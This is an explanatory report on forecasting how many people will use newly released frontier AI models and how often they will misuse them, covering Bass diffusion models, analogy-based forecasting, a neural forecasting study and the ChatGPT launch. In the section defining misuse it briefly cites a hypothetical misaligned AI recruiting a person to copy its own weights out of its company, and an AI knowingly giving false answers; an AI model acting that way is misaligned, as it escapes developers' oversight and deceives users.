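# Forecasting uptake and misuse of newly released frontier AI models

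## What is being predicted when a new AI model is released?

Forecasting the uptake and misuse of an AI model means estimating, before its release or in the first days afterwards, how many people will use it, what they will use it for, and how often some of them will use it to cause harm. The forecasts concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are released. These models learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to writing software, which makes their use hard to predict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on how users prompt them and on the tools and software around them.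 It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Forms of release

Developers release models in three main ways. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Under general access, the developer keeps the weights and the public uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API), so every request passes through servers the company controls. Under gated access, the developer also keeps the weights but admits only approved users. Google chose gated access for Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described in October 2026 as the company's strongest frontier model. Selected cybersecurity experts get Carbon before its wider release, according to The Free Press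 Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), argues that limiting users and permitted uses gives a bad actor fewer opportunities to reach a dangerous capability.

After granting general or gated access, a company can still switch the model off, cap the number of requests, add a filter or close an account. It cannot reverse an open-weight release, because other people have copies on their own machines; *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as coming with "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can also tamper with the weights and run the model without oversight, and it links powerful open-weight models to many misuse incidents. It puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending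 on the capability. If that gap holds, a capability that first appears in a model on one company's servers will be available in a downloadable model within about a year.

Even when a release is reversible, quick changes to the deployment help mainly with risks that grow continuously and much less with sudden, severe harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on practice among leading AI developers.

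Forecasts need to be more accurate for open-weight releases than for models a company runs on its own servers. A company that underestimates demand for a hosted model, or abuse of it, can see the error in its logs within days and respond. After an open-weight release, the developer has no such logs, and it is too late for a better forecast to change the decision.

### Measures of uptake

Uptake means how many people or organisations use a model, how much they use it, and how soon after release they start. No single number measures all three, and the available figures often conflict.

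Sign-ups count the accounts that people create, including those they open once and abandon. Meta's social network Threads reached 100 million sign-ups in 2023 faster than OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* attributes this largely to a one-click link with Instagram and its existing users.

Active users are the people who use a service within some window of time, so the count depends on the length of the window. ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users in May 2026, but ChatGPT was still short of a billion weekly users in late July, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reported. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions that OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Google's and Meta's, because OpenAI publishes weekly figures and the other two publish monthly ones. Most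 of these counts also describe a service rather than a model. When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for everyone on ChatGPT's free tier in August 2026, the new model gained hundreds of millions of users who had not chosen it.

The volume of work a model does can be measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that it reads and writes. Pichai said in October 2026 that Google's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Token use can grow faster than the number of users, because models that work as agents, calling tools and writing code over many steps, use far more tokens on a task than a chatbot does. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that token counts can rise in this way while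 the underlying demand stays the same.

Spending depends on price as well as use. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks what American businesses pay for AI through the payments company Ramp. Their AI spending rose 1.65% in October 2026, while the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month. If all the money had gone on tokens at the average price, the number of tokens bought would have risen by about 29%. Spending is also very concentrated, with 1% of the businesses accounting for 80% of the revenue that reaches OpenAI and Anthropic.

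Downloads are the usual measure of uptake for open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) collected counts from Hugging Face, the main public site for such models, where any request for a model file counts as a download. Automated test systems and bots inflate these counts, but a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of employees adds only one download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, which outdated software kept loading without any meaningful use. It therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

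Lambert and Brand's own figures show how far downloads and use can diverge. Alibaba's Qwen models led in downloads, with 942 million by March 2026, but DeepSeek led in tokens on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send requests to many different models. Meta's Llama models went from 37% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January 2025 to zero a year later, while their cumulative downloads, which can only rise, passed 470 million. Part of the discrepancy arises because the OpenRouter data cover only the ten most-used open models each month and so undercount a family like Qwen, whose use is spread over many small models. Lambert and Brand still find that downloads and the available usage data follow the same broad trends, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* considers filtered downloads more reliable than OpenRouter, which has a limited range of models and users. Downloads are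 therefore good enough for comparing countries or years, but they don't measure how many people use a given open model.

The ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 depends on the measure. Anthropic sold about $17 billion in the third quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, and in October 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic while 40.6% paid OpenAI. But EMARKETER expected 30% of US internet users to use ChatGPT weekly in 2026 and 5.4% to use Claude, according to its article *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor with a stake in the answer, wants people to watch tokens instead of revenue. He is probably right for someone planning servers, but a forecast of misuse needs a count of people, and revenue would be a poor substitute for that.

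### What counts as misuse

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to do something harmful, against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. They distinguish this from a mistake, in which the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving a confident answer that it has reason to believe is false.

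When people misuse an AI system, it may be working exactly as designed, and the risk comes from human intent (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Evidence that a model seldom errs is therefore a poor guide to how often people will abuse it, and a more reliable model may even be more useful to people who intend harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats malicious use and malfunctions in separate chapters. Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap, however, and imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company.

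Some authors define "misuse" more broadly. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) includes accidental misuse by ordinary users, and quotes a draft of the European Union's AI Act in which "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Under that definition, someone who innocently relies on a chatbot for a job its provider did not intend has misused it. Two forecasts of misuse can differ greatly just because they define the word differently. The narrower, deliberate sense suits the calculation below because a person who means harm will often try again after a refusal, while a careless user mostly has no reason to.

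### From users to successful misuse

The simplest forecast of misuse is a multiplication:

**successful misuses = users × share who attempt misuse × share of attempts that succeed**

The Frontier Model Forum lists much the same factors for turning test results into estimates of risk: the number of potential actors, how likely they are to pursue harmful goals, and how likely they are to succeed in real conditions. It adds that there is no consensus on method and that any such estimate depends heavily on judgement.

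Suppose that 10 million people use a new model in its first month, that between 0.01% and 0.1% of them attempt some defined kind of misuse, and that between 1% and 10% of attempts succeed, in the sense that the model gives the harmful help. The number of people who try is then between 1,000 and 10,000. At the low end, 1% of 1,000 attempts gives 10 successes. At the high end, 10% of 10,000 gives 1,000. Both inputs looked fairly narrow, a factor of ten each, and the result spans a factor of a hundred. (Taking the extremes of every factor together exaggerates the spread; the proper way to combine uncertain factors into a range is a subject of its own.)

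The same number of successful misuse attempts can call for different responses. A thousand attempts with a 10% success rate give 100 successes, and so do 10,000 attempts with a 1% rate. Better safeguards are the obvious remedy in the first case, where safeguards are weak, but in the second, where they are already fairly strong, finding and removing the people who keep trying may do more good.

The example assumes one attempt per person. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and someone makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A forecaster who uses the per-attempt success rate as the per-person rate will greatly underestimate how often persistent users succeed.

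Successful misuse can lead to harm only if the person acts on the help, and they may lack the materials or the nerve, or get caught. The forecast therefore needs another factor, the share of successes that lead to real harm. If that share is one in a hundred, the 10 to 1,000 successes become an expected 0.1 to 10 harmful events. The share is usually the hardest factor for a developer to observe, because it depends on what happens away from the model.

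If the other factors stay fixed, the number of successful misuses rises in proportion to uptake. If 30 million people use the model instead of 10 million, every figure above triples, and at a billion users the same rates give 1,000 to 100,000 successes. Any error in the uptake forecast therefore carries over into the misuse forecast, so the two belong together. The factors can also change together. Vetting reduces the number of users and presumably the share of them who mean harm. Publishing the weights lets users remove safeguards, which raises the share of attempts that succeed.

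Theft of a model's weights during training is one important exception to this proportionality, because a sophisticated adversary could do damage with them before the model has any public users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources typically becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely deployed.

### Decisions that rest on the forecasts

Capacity planners need the uptake forecast first, because AI companies must book much of their computing power years before they know how much customers will use (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cloud commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it noncancelable. Guessing too low is also a problem. Pichai said that developers' use of Google's new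 Gemini 4 Argon grew three and a half times faster in its first week than use of Gemini 3 had, despite limited capacity. When servers are full, recorded use is only a lower bound on demand, and a forecaster who later treats it as total demand will guess too low again.

Safety teams need both forecasts. Shah and colleagues propose predicting when a model will reach a dangerous level of capability and using that prediction to decide when to prepare safeguards. The number of attempts determines how many people an abuse team needs. If one reviewer can handle 50 accounts a day, reviewing the 1,000 to 10,000 people in the example would take 20 to 200 days of work, not counting false alarms. Staged access lets the company choose the number of users. With 10,000 users in the first stage and the same rates as before, the expected number of successes falls to between 0.01 and 1. Outside the company,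 people who maintain software or critical infrastructure need enough warning to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same model.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast can guide these decisions even if it can't be scored afterwards. To be scorable, it must include a defined quantity, a date, and a source for determining the outcome. A tripwire, which is a threshold that a company sets in advance for triggering a planned response, needs the same precision.

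OpenAI's best-known target shows why a forecast of uptake needs to define what it counts. The company had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). On 28 July 2026, The Information reported from internal OpenAI figures that ChatGPT was only then approaching that number. Three days later OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users", but CTV News quoted the claim as covering all the company's models. An August announcement, covered in Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, confirmed that ChatGPT itself had a billion weekly users. OpenAI missed its original target by all of these measures. A looser prediction of "a billion users by the end of June 2026" would have been right if it counted monthly users but wrong if it counted weekly ones.

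Forecasts about misuse are harder to settle. A developer can count only the attempts that its monitoring detects, and for open-weight models it may see none. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. A forecaster can use a proxy, such as the number of accounts that a developer reports banning for cybercrime in the six months after launch. That number has a date and a source, but it also goes up when detection improves, even if misuse does not.

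## How can uptake be predicted before launch and in the first days after it?

The standard mathematical model of how a new product spreads comes from marketing research. Frank Bass published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven consumer durables, goods that people buy once and keep for years. It predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, although the sales had already happened. Researchers still use it as the benchmark for newer forecasting methods.

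### The Bass model

In the Bass model people adopt a product for one of two reasons. Some respond to advertising or news, and others copy people who already have the product. If N is the number of people who have adopted it so far, new adoptions arrive at the rate

**dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)**

Here M is the number of people who will ever adopt, so M − N is the number who have not yet adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which each remaining person adopts regardless of what anyone else does. The coefficient of imitation, q, is the strength of existing adopters' influence, which matters more as the share who have adopted, N/M, rises. According to *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025), a higher p speeds up early adoption, and a higher q steepens the later part of the curve.

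Adoption accelerates while imitation is building up and slows when few people are left to convert. If q is larger than p, the rate of new adoptions peaks at time

**t\* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)**

If q is 0.38 and p is 0.03, ln(q/p) is 2.54, and dividing by p + q = 0.41 puts the peak about 6.2 periods after launch. If p is 0.01 instead, ln(q/p) is 3.64, and dividing by 0.39 puts the peak at about 9.3 periods. (A period can be any unit of time, as long as p and q are rates for that unit.) Lowering p by 0.02, a difference no survey could measure reliably, therefore makes the peak come about 50% later. The peak is only about 10% lower. Its height is M(p + q)²/4q, so in a market of 10 million the busiest period brings about 1.11 million new users in the first case and 1.00 million in the second. If the period is a month, a capacity planner who misjudged p in this way would have roughly the right number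 of servers, but about three months too early or too late.

Several assumptions of the Bass model fit AI products badly. A technical note by DecisionPro describes it as a tool for forecasting first purchases of an innovation that has no close competitors. Frontier models have close competitors, and their users can leave, but N, the equation's count of adopters, can never fall. The equation leaves out how much each adopter uses the product. When a company makes a new model the default in an existing app, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna, uptake doesn't require advertising or imitation. The Bass model is more plausible for a new kind of service, or for an AI model that people have to seek out.

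### Why the first users reveal so little about the final number

Multiplying out the brackets in the Bass equation gives

**dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − qN²/M**

Soon after launch, N is much smaller than M and the last term is close to zero, so early data can show only the starting rate, pM, and the initial growth rate, q − p. Only the last term allows M to be separated from p. Until it becomes large enough to measure, a small market where a high share of people adopt independently looks like a large market where a low share do. The two markets in this table both start at 300,000 adoptions a period and have the same initial growth rate.

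| Periods since launch | Adopters if M is 10 million (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | Adopters if M is 30 million (p = 0.01, q = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.358 million | 0.359 million |
| 2 | 0.851 million | 0.863 million |
| 3 | 1.51 million | 1.56 million |
| 4 | 2.33 million | 2.52 million |
| 8 | 6.52 million | 9.93 million |
| Eventually | 10 million | 30 million |

After three periods and 1.5 million users, the two curves are still only 4% apart, even though one market is three times as large as the other. An outage or a popular video could easily cause a gap of that size.

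Marketing researchers had long noticed that estimates of M could swing wildly even halfway through a product's spread, and some blamed the estimation methods. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable, because no unbiased method can estimate M precisely before roughly M^(2/3) people have adopted. Where imitation drives nearly all adoption, reaching that number takes about two-thirds of the time needed to reach the peak. The coefficient of imitation is much easier to estimate.

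For a market of 10 million, M^(2/3) is about 46,000 people, and both products in the table would pass that number within the first sixth of a period because they have many adopters who don't wait for others. So the theorem by itself doesn't explain the table. But it gives a lower limit, which assumes that adoption follows the Bass equation and that the forecaster already knows q and pM and sees the exact time of every adoption. None of this holds for real launches, and a deviation of one or two per cent from the curve is enough to hide the difference between the two markets.

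Baek and colleagues also tested the theory by fitting the Bass model to Amazon products, with reviews as a stand-in for purchases. Errors in M shrank with additional data at about the rate the theorem predicts. They then fitted a closely related epidemic model to American records of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of its height were wrong by more than 50%. When they supplied the final size of the epidemic in advance, almost 90% of the forecasts at the same stage were within 50%, so the information missing from early forecasts is mostly the size of the market.

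Other curves have the same weakness. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula for the citations that a scientific paper collects and applied it to open-weight AI models. They counted the new versions that other people made of each model by training it further. Their formula for the count after t months is

**c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1**

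where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameter μ determines how soon interest peaks and σ how slowly it fades. The third parameter, λ, determines the ceiling, because the count approaches e^λ − 1 as time passes. A λ of 10 means about 22,000 derived models in the end. For most models the fit gave plausible values, but for a few it gave a λ of 100,000 or more, and the implied ceiling is then a number with over 43,000 digits. The data had evidently contained almost no information about where growth would stop.

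They also fitted the curve to the first 20 days of downloads of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, and predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand counted only 942 million downloads for the whole Qwen family by March 2026. Unless the two counting methods differ greatly, the forecast for a single DeepSeek model was much too high.

Statistical methods can at least expose this uncertainty. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* shows how to compute standard errors for the Bass parameters, and how much data a forecaster needs for a chosen accuracy. But these standard errors assume that uptake follows the Bass curve, so they leave out the possibility that it doesn't.

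### Forecasting by analogy

If early data can't determine M, the forecaster has to use outside information, usually from other products that are further along. Baek and colleagues took this approach with COVID-19 in 2020. They estimated the size of the outbreak in American regions where infections had already peaked, and used those estimates for similar regions where infections were still rising. Forecasts made this way well before the target date had much smaller errors than those made by fitting each region on its own.

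In 1992, the planners of DIRECTV, an American satellite television service, needed a five-year forecast before it had any subscribers. Their forecasters used the Bass model and based its parameters partly on potential customers' stated intentions and partly on "guessing by analogy" from the histories of similar services, according to *The Bass Model In Action*, a short summary of uses of the model. Bass and colleagues (2001), in *DIRECTV*, compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and judged it "quite good".

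This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because the forecast was made two years before the period it covered. But the forecasters assessed their own accuracy, and companies rarely publish forecasts that failed. Apart from one that can't be scored, the other cases in *The Bass Model In Action* are also successes, including a forecast of music CD sales and routine predictions of box-office takings. In the case that can't be scored, the US Department of Energy used a survey of home builders in 1980 to choose p and q for solar batteries, concluded that the technology was not yet good enough to spread by word of mouth, and postponed its introduction. The forecast may have been right, but the postponement meant there was no launch to test it against.

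*High-Definition Television* reports that three published forecasts of the technology's sales, all made before its planned introduction in the mid-1990s, differed widely. It proposes systematically grouping past products by how demand for them developed and how companies made and marketed them, then forecasting a new product's sales from the group it belongs to.

To forecast uptake of an AI model, a company could choose four earlier releases that are comparable in capability, access, price and users. It would align their adoption curves by release date and divide each curve by that model's total users after six months, so that the curves can be compared by shape regardless of size. Suppose the four models had gained 8%, 12%, 20% and 25% of their six-month users by the end of the first week. Before launch, the company has to estimate the new model's six-month total separately, for example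 from a survey or the number of its existing customers. If it expects 10 million users in six months, the four curves imply between 0.8 million and 2.5 million by the end of the first week.

The model then gains 1.2 million users in its first week after release. Scaling up by each of the four shapes gives six-month totals of 15 million, 10 million, 6 million and 4.8 million, a range based on the model's own users. The second week helps to choose between the shapes. If the fastest starter gained another 10% of its six-month total in its second week, the same pattern would bring the new model 480,000 more users. If the slowest starter gained another 9%, its pattern would bring 1.35 million. An actual gain of 1.3 million would give the slowest starter's shape much more weight and move the forecast towards 15 million.

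This method depends on which launches the company treats as comparable. A new default model inside an established app resembles earlier changes of default more than it resembles the launch of a new app. The method is of little use for a model with no real precedent.

Forecasting from similar past launches is also risky because a few AI models get most of the uptake. Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 models on Hugging Face accounted for 80% of all downloads. The average of a handful of past launches can therefore depend almost entirely on whether one of them was a hit. The median is more stable, but a forecaster who uses only the median will miss the hits, which are the launches that overload servers and abuse teams.

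Characteristics visible on a model's page give some indication of which models will be popular. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face and trained classifiers to separate the top 10% by monthly downloads from the bottom 80%, excluding those in between. The inputs included documentation length, number of files and model size. Given one popular and one unpopular model at random, the best classifier would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. It performed considerably worse when trained on one group of models and tested on another, especially when the groups came from different kinds of organisation.

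Some of these clues would not have been available at launch. Wu and colleagues collected all the data in February 2026, at least six months after each model's creation, and a developer whose model becomes popular has good reason to write longer documentation. The classifier also only sorts models into popular and unpopular, and does not forecast how many people will use one.

### Generating whole adoption paths

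*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates both analogy and revision. A "cold start" is the period before launch and just after it, when a product has little or no history. "Diffusion" here refers to a machine-learning technique used in image generators, not to the spread of a product as in the Bass model.

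The system takes three inputs. The first is a set of fixed descriptors, which are facts about the product known before launch, such as a processor's clock speed or the organisation behind a language model. The second is a set of adoption curves from similar past products. The third is the new product's own adoption record so far, once it has one.

The system picks the past products whose descriptors differ least from the new product's. It gives each one a weight proportional to e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two sets of descriptors and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With γ = 1 and squared distances of 0, 1 and 2, three past products would get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Zhou and colleagues feed each weight into a neural network alongside a compressed version of the product's curve, instead of multiplying the curve by the weight, and let training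 determine how much similarity should matter. In their tests, this refinement reduced errors by only about 2%.

Before launch, the network condenses the descriptors and past curves into a list of numbers called the state. It then updates the state with each new day or week of real data. To forecast the next value, the system starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the state, until a plausible value remains. Zhou and colleagues trained the network to do this by adding noise to real observations of past products and having it estimate the added noise.

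The system then treats the value it has just generated as a real observation, updates the state, and generates the next value. It repeats this until the end of the forecast period, which produces one possible future path. Each run starts from different noise, so it gives a different path. In the study of language models, the team generated 100 paths for each forecast. New observations change the state without retraining the network, so the same system works before and after launch.

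When forecasts are fed back in as data, an error on the second day distorts the forecast for the third. Zhou and colleagues prove that the errors stay bounded if a quantity κ is below 1. κ is larger when a wrong value shifts the system's state a lot, when a shift in the state changes the next forecast a lot, and when past changes to the state fade slowly. The bound on the error contains the factor 1/(1 − κ), which is 2 when κ is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 100 when it is 0.99, and they recommend keeping κ between 0.5 and 0.8. The guarantee only limits the distance between the trained system and the best possible system of the same design, which could itself be wrong about a new product.

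Complete paths matter most for forecasting peak load. For example, a launch might be certain to bring 100,000 requests a second on one day and 20,000 on every other day, with the spike equally likely to come on day 2 or day 7. The average forecast for each of those two days is 60,000, so a planner who looked only at the average curve would buy capacity for 60,000 and run out whichever day the spike came. Every path peaks at 100,000, which is the capacity the planner needs.

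Ranges for individual days also don't show how likely demand is to exceed capacity at least once. If the chance of an overload is 5% on each of ten days, the chance of at least one is 5% if overloads always happen on all ten days together, about 40% if the days are independent, and 50% if there is never more than one overload. A forecaster with a set of complete demand paths for the ten days can estimate this chance by counting how many paths exceed capacity on any day. The same method would work for an abuse team that can review a limited number of accounts a day, provided the paths describe flagged accounts and not total users.

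### Tests on processors and language models

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on two sets of products and compared it with four other methods. Their simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the central forecast and the actual outcome. To score the whole range of a forecast, they use the pinball loss. If a forecast gives demand a 90% chance of staying below 100, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit above 100 and 0.1 for each unit below. The penalty is therefore 18 if demand is 120 and 2 if it is 80, so a forecaster can't do well by always setting the upper limit too low. Averaging this loss over 99 levels from 1% to 99% approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises ranges that are too wide as well as ranges that miss. Lower scores are better on both measures.

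The first study covers 86 Intel processors, with weekly sales recorded for up to 187 weeks. The descriptors are the processor's generation, number of cores, clock speed and average selling price. The second covers 12 language-model repositories (the pages from which people download models) on Hugging Face, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Meta's Llama and Mistral's models. Its descriptors are the publishing organisation, the model's size and whether users must accept terms before downloading it. The data come from a public record of the repositories trending on the site each day between July 2023 and June 2025. The 12 repositories had 44 separate spells on the trending list, and Zhou and colleagues kept the 24 that lasted at least ten days. They gave the system data from the first five days of each spell, and it forecast the number of new "likes" per day, on a logarithmic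 scale, for the next five.

| Method | Processors, 1–8 weeks ahead | Processors, 9–16 weeks ahead | Language models, 5-day forecast | Language models, error in peak daily likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' system | 14.52 | 19.96 | 0.38 | 55 |
| TiGo-ETS | 17.16 | 23.61 | 0.45 | 70 |
| Quantile regression forest | 21.02 | 26.98 | 0.49 | 78 |
| Bayesian nonparametric model | 26.78 | 33.81 | 0.52 | 85 |
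| Bass model | 30.82 | 35.12 | 0.58 | 95 |

The first three columns of numbers are mean absolute errors. Those for processors are in scaled units, so they are useful only for comparing methods. The new system does better than the best rival in every column, by about 15% in each of these three. Its advantage in CRPS is 26% for processors at the shorter horizon, 21% for processors at the longer one, and 13% for language models. An error of 0.38 on the logarithmic scale means being off by a factor of about 1.46. If a repository actually gained 100 likes in a day, a typical miss would be a forecast of about 68 or 146. The Bass model's error of 0.58 means being off by a factor of about 1.79.

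The best rival, TiGo-ETS, also forecasts by analogy, combining curves from past products. For processors in the first eight weeks, switching from the Bass model to TiGo-ETS removes more than five times as much error as switching from TiGo-ETS to the new system. For language models, it removes almost twice as much. A company that can't build the neural network would therefore still get most of the benefit from a careful library of past launches. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the curves of similar products from their own system raised its error on language models by 13%, compared with 5% when they removed the descriptors.

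The processor study is the larger of the two, but Zhou and colleagues divided each processor's weekly sales by its highest weekly sales, a figure nobody knows at launch. This makes products of different sizes comparable, but it also removes much of the uncertainty about scale, which Baek and colleagues identified as the main obstacle to early forecasts. The results are therefore good evidence that the system can predict the shape of a sales curve, and much weaker evidence that it can predict the size.

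The language-model study is closer to the subject but very small. Its 24 spells come from 12 repositories, several of them from the same organisation, so they are not 24 independent cases. Zhou and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference between 0.38 and 0.45, and a few unusual repositories could account for it. They also chose the similar curves for each repository from the other 11, and they describe no rule against using later releases. A forecast for a Llama 2 model from 2023 could therefore use the curve of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, which was not yet available.

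Likes are a weak proxy for use. Among the models that Wu and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between total likes and monthly downloads was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The correlation is low partly because old models keep their likes after people stop downloading them, so new likes may track new downloads more closely. Even so, people can like a model in a second without ever running it. The trending record also included monthly downloads, and a forecast of those would have been more useful for planning for uptake, despite the known problems with download counts.

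### Forecasts conditional on success

The most serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues say the system can forecast before launch but don't report how accurate those forecasts are. For language models, every score in the table comes from forecasts made after five days of data, and they illustrate the prelaunch case only with an example and some generated curves. The processor scores come from forecasts made at successive points in each product's life, with no separate score for the period before the first sale.

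A spell on the trending list also does not always start with a launch. The 24 spells come from 12 repositories, and each repository can launch only once, so at most 12 spells can have begun with a launch. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, before the data begin on 29 July, which rules out the two Llama 2 repositories and lowers the maximum to ten. The other spells, at least 14, are later bursts of attention to models that users had known for some time.

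A developer who wants a forecast before release doesn't know whether the model will trend at all, or whether it will stay on the list for ten days. The study answers a conditional question: how will attention develop, given that the repository is already trending and will go on doing so for at least ten days? The forecast a developer needs has to include the other possibilities:

**expected uptake = P(trends) × uptake if it trends + P(does not trend) × uptake if it does not**

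Suppose that 5% of new models trend and gain 2,000 likes each in ten days, while the rest gain 20. The average is 119, but a forecaster who had learned only from trending models would predict 2,000, about 17 times too many. A widely awaited release from a famous laboratory may have a probability of trending close to 1, in which case this error nearly disappears. The ten-day rule still matters there, because it removed 20 of the 44 spells, all of them short, so the system had few examples of interest that flares up and dies within a week. A company deciding whether to rent extra servers for a month would want to know whether interest is likely to fade that quickly.

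The selection also weakens the study's evidence on restricting access. In the prelaunch curves, requiring users to accept terms lowers expected adoption and widens the range. But four of the five repositories with that requirement belong to Meta, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the terms from that of being a Llama model. Accepting terms is also a much smaller obstacle than gated access like Google's for Gemini 4 Carbon.

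A fair test of prelaunch forecasting would cover every model that a set of developers released over some period, including those that attracted no attention. Before each release, forecasters would predict a range for downloads or active users, using only earlier launches. They would then score every forecast against the actual figures. They would have to record downloads daily as the models appear, because Bhandari and colleagues found that Hugging Face provides only a running total and no history.

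## How fast do new models spread, and how well was it predicted?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview", and its staff expected few people to use it. In a poll on the company's internal messaging service, most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000 users, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Misuse scales with uptake, so a misuse forecast based on even 50,000 users would also have been 20 times too low.

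### The launch of ChatGPT

Accounts differ on how many users people at OpenAI guessed ChatGPT would attract. The Verge, which interviewed four people who worked on ChatGPT, reports that someone suggested a million and that colleagues called this wildly optimistic. A year before The Verge's report, The Atlantic described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes that passage, which relies on one employee's account. He notes in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that the Atlantic article, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, drew on Hao's research for a book, so the book can't independently confirm the article.

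The poll and the betting pool may have been separate events, or perhaps nobody was willing to bet on a million. The betting pool is easier to score because it had a fixed period. As The Verge describes it, the poll asked only how many users ChatGPT would get, so someone who answered 50,000 could have meant the first day or the first year. By both accounts, most of the staff were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

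The figure of a million is also poorly supported. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* traced it to a single tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and accepted it but cautioned that Altman had a product to promote. The Atlantic credits the tweet to OpenAI's president. If anything, the count understates demand, since users in Japan crashed the site within hours of the launch and for weeks many visitors saw only a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity.

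Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would not have shipped it just before a holiday if he had known how big it would be. The team spent much of the last two weeks before launch attacking its own system to find safety problems. But according to The Atlantic, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise the launch had happened.

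The low guesses were reasonable given the staff's comparisons. They knew of no successful chatbot of this kind. Facebook had just taken its Galactica bot offline after it generated false research, and a chatbot OpenAI showed at a Microsoft conference earlier in the year had attracted almost no interest. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus, who helped build ChatGPT, recalled that many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had failed and said he knew the odds were poor. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was also not much stronger than its predecessor, and models of that strength had so far attracted a fairly small, technical audience.

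Capability was the wrong basis for choosing a reference class (the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate). The model behind ChatGPT had hardly changed, but many more people could use it because it was free and they only had to type a question. Free consumer apps would have been a better reference class. AI Impacts found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had spread substantially faster than ChatGPT, and that the Android version of Instagram had passed a million users within a day.

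The staff's main mistake was giving too narrow a range. Most free apps still fail, so a forecaster who used this wider class might also have given 50,000 as the most likely outcome. But that forecast would have included a small chance of a million or more, enough to justify planning for extra servers and abuse reviewers.

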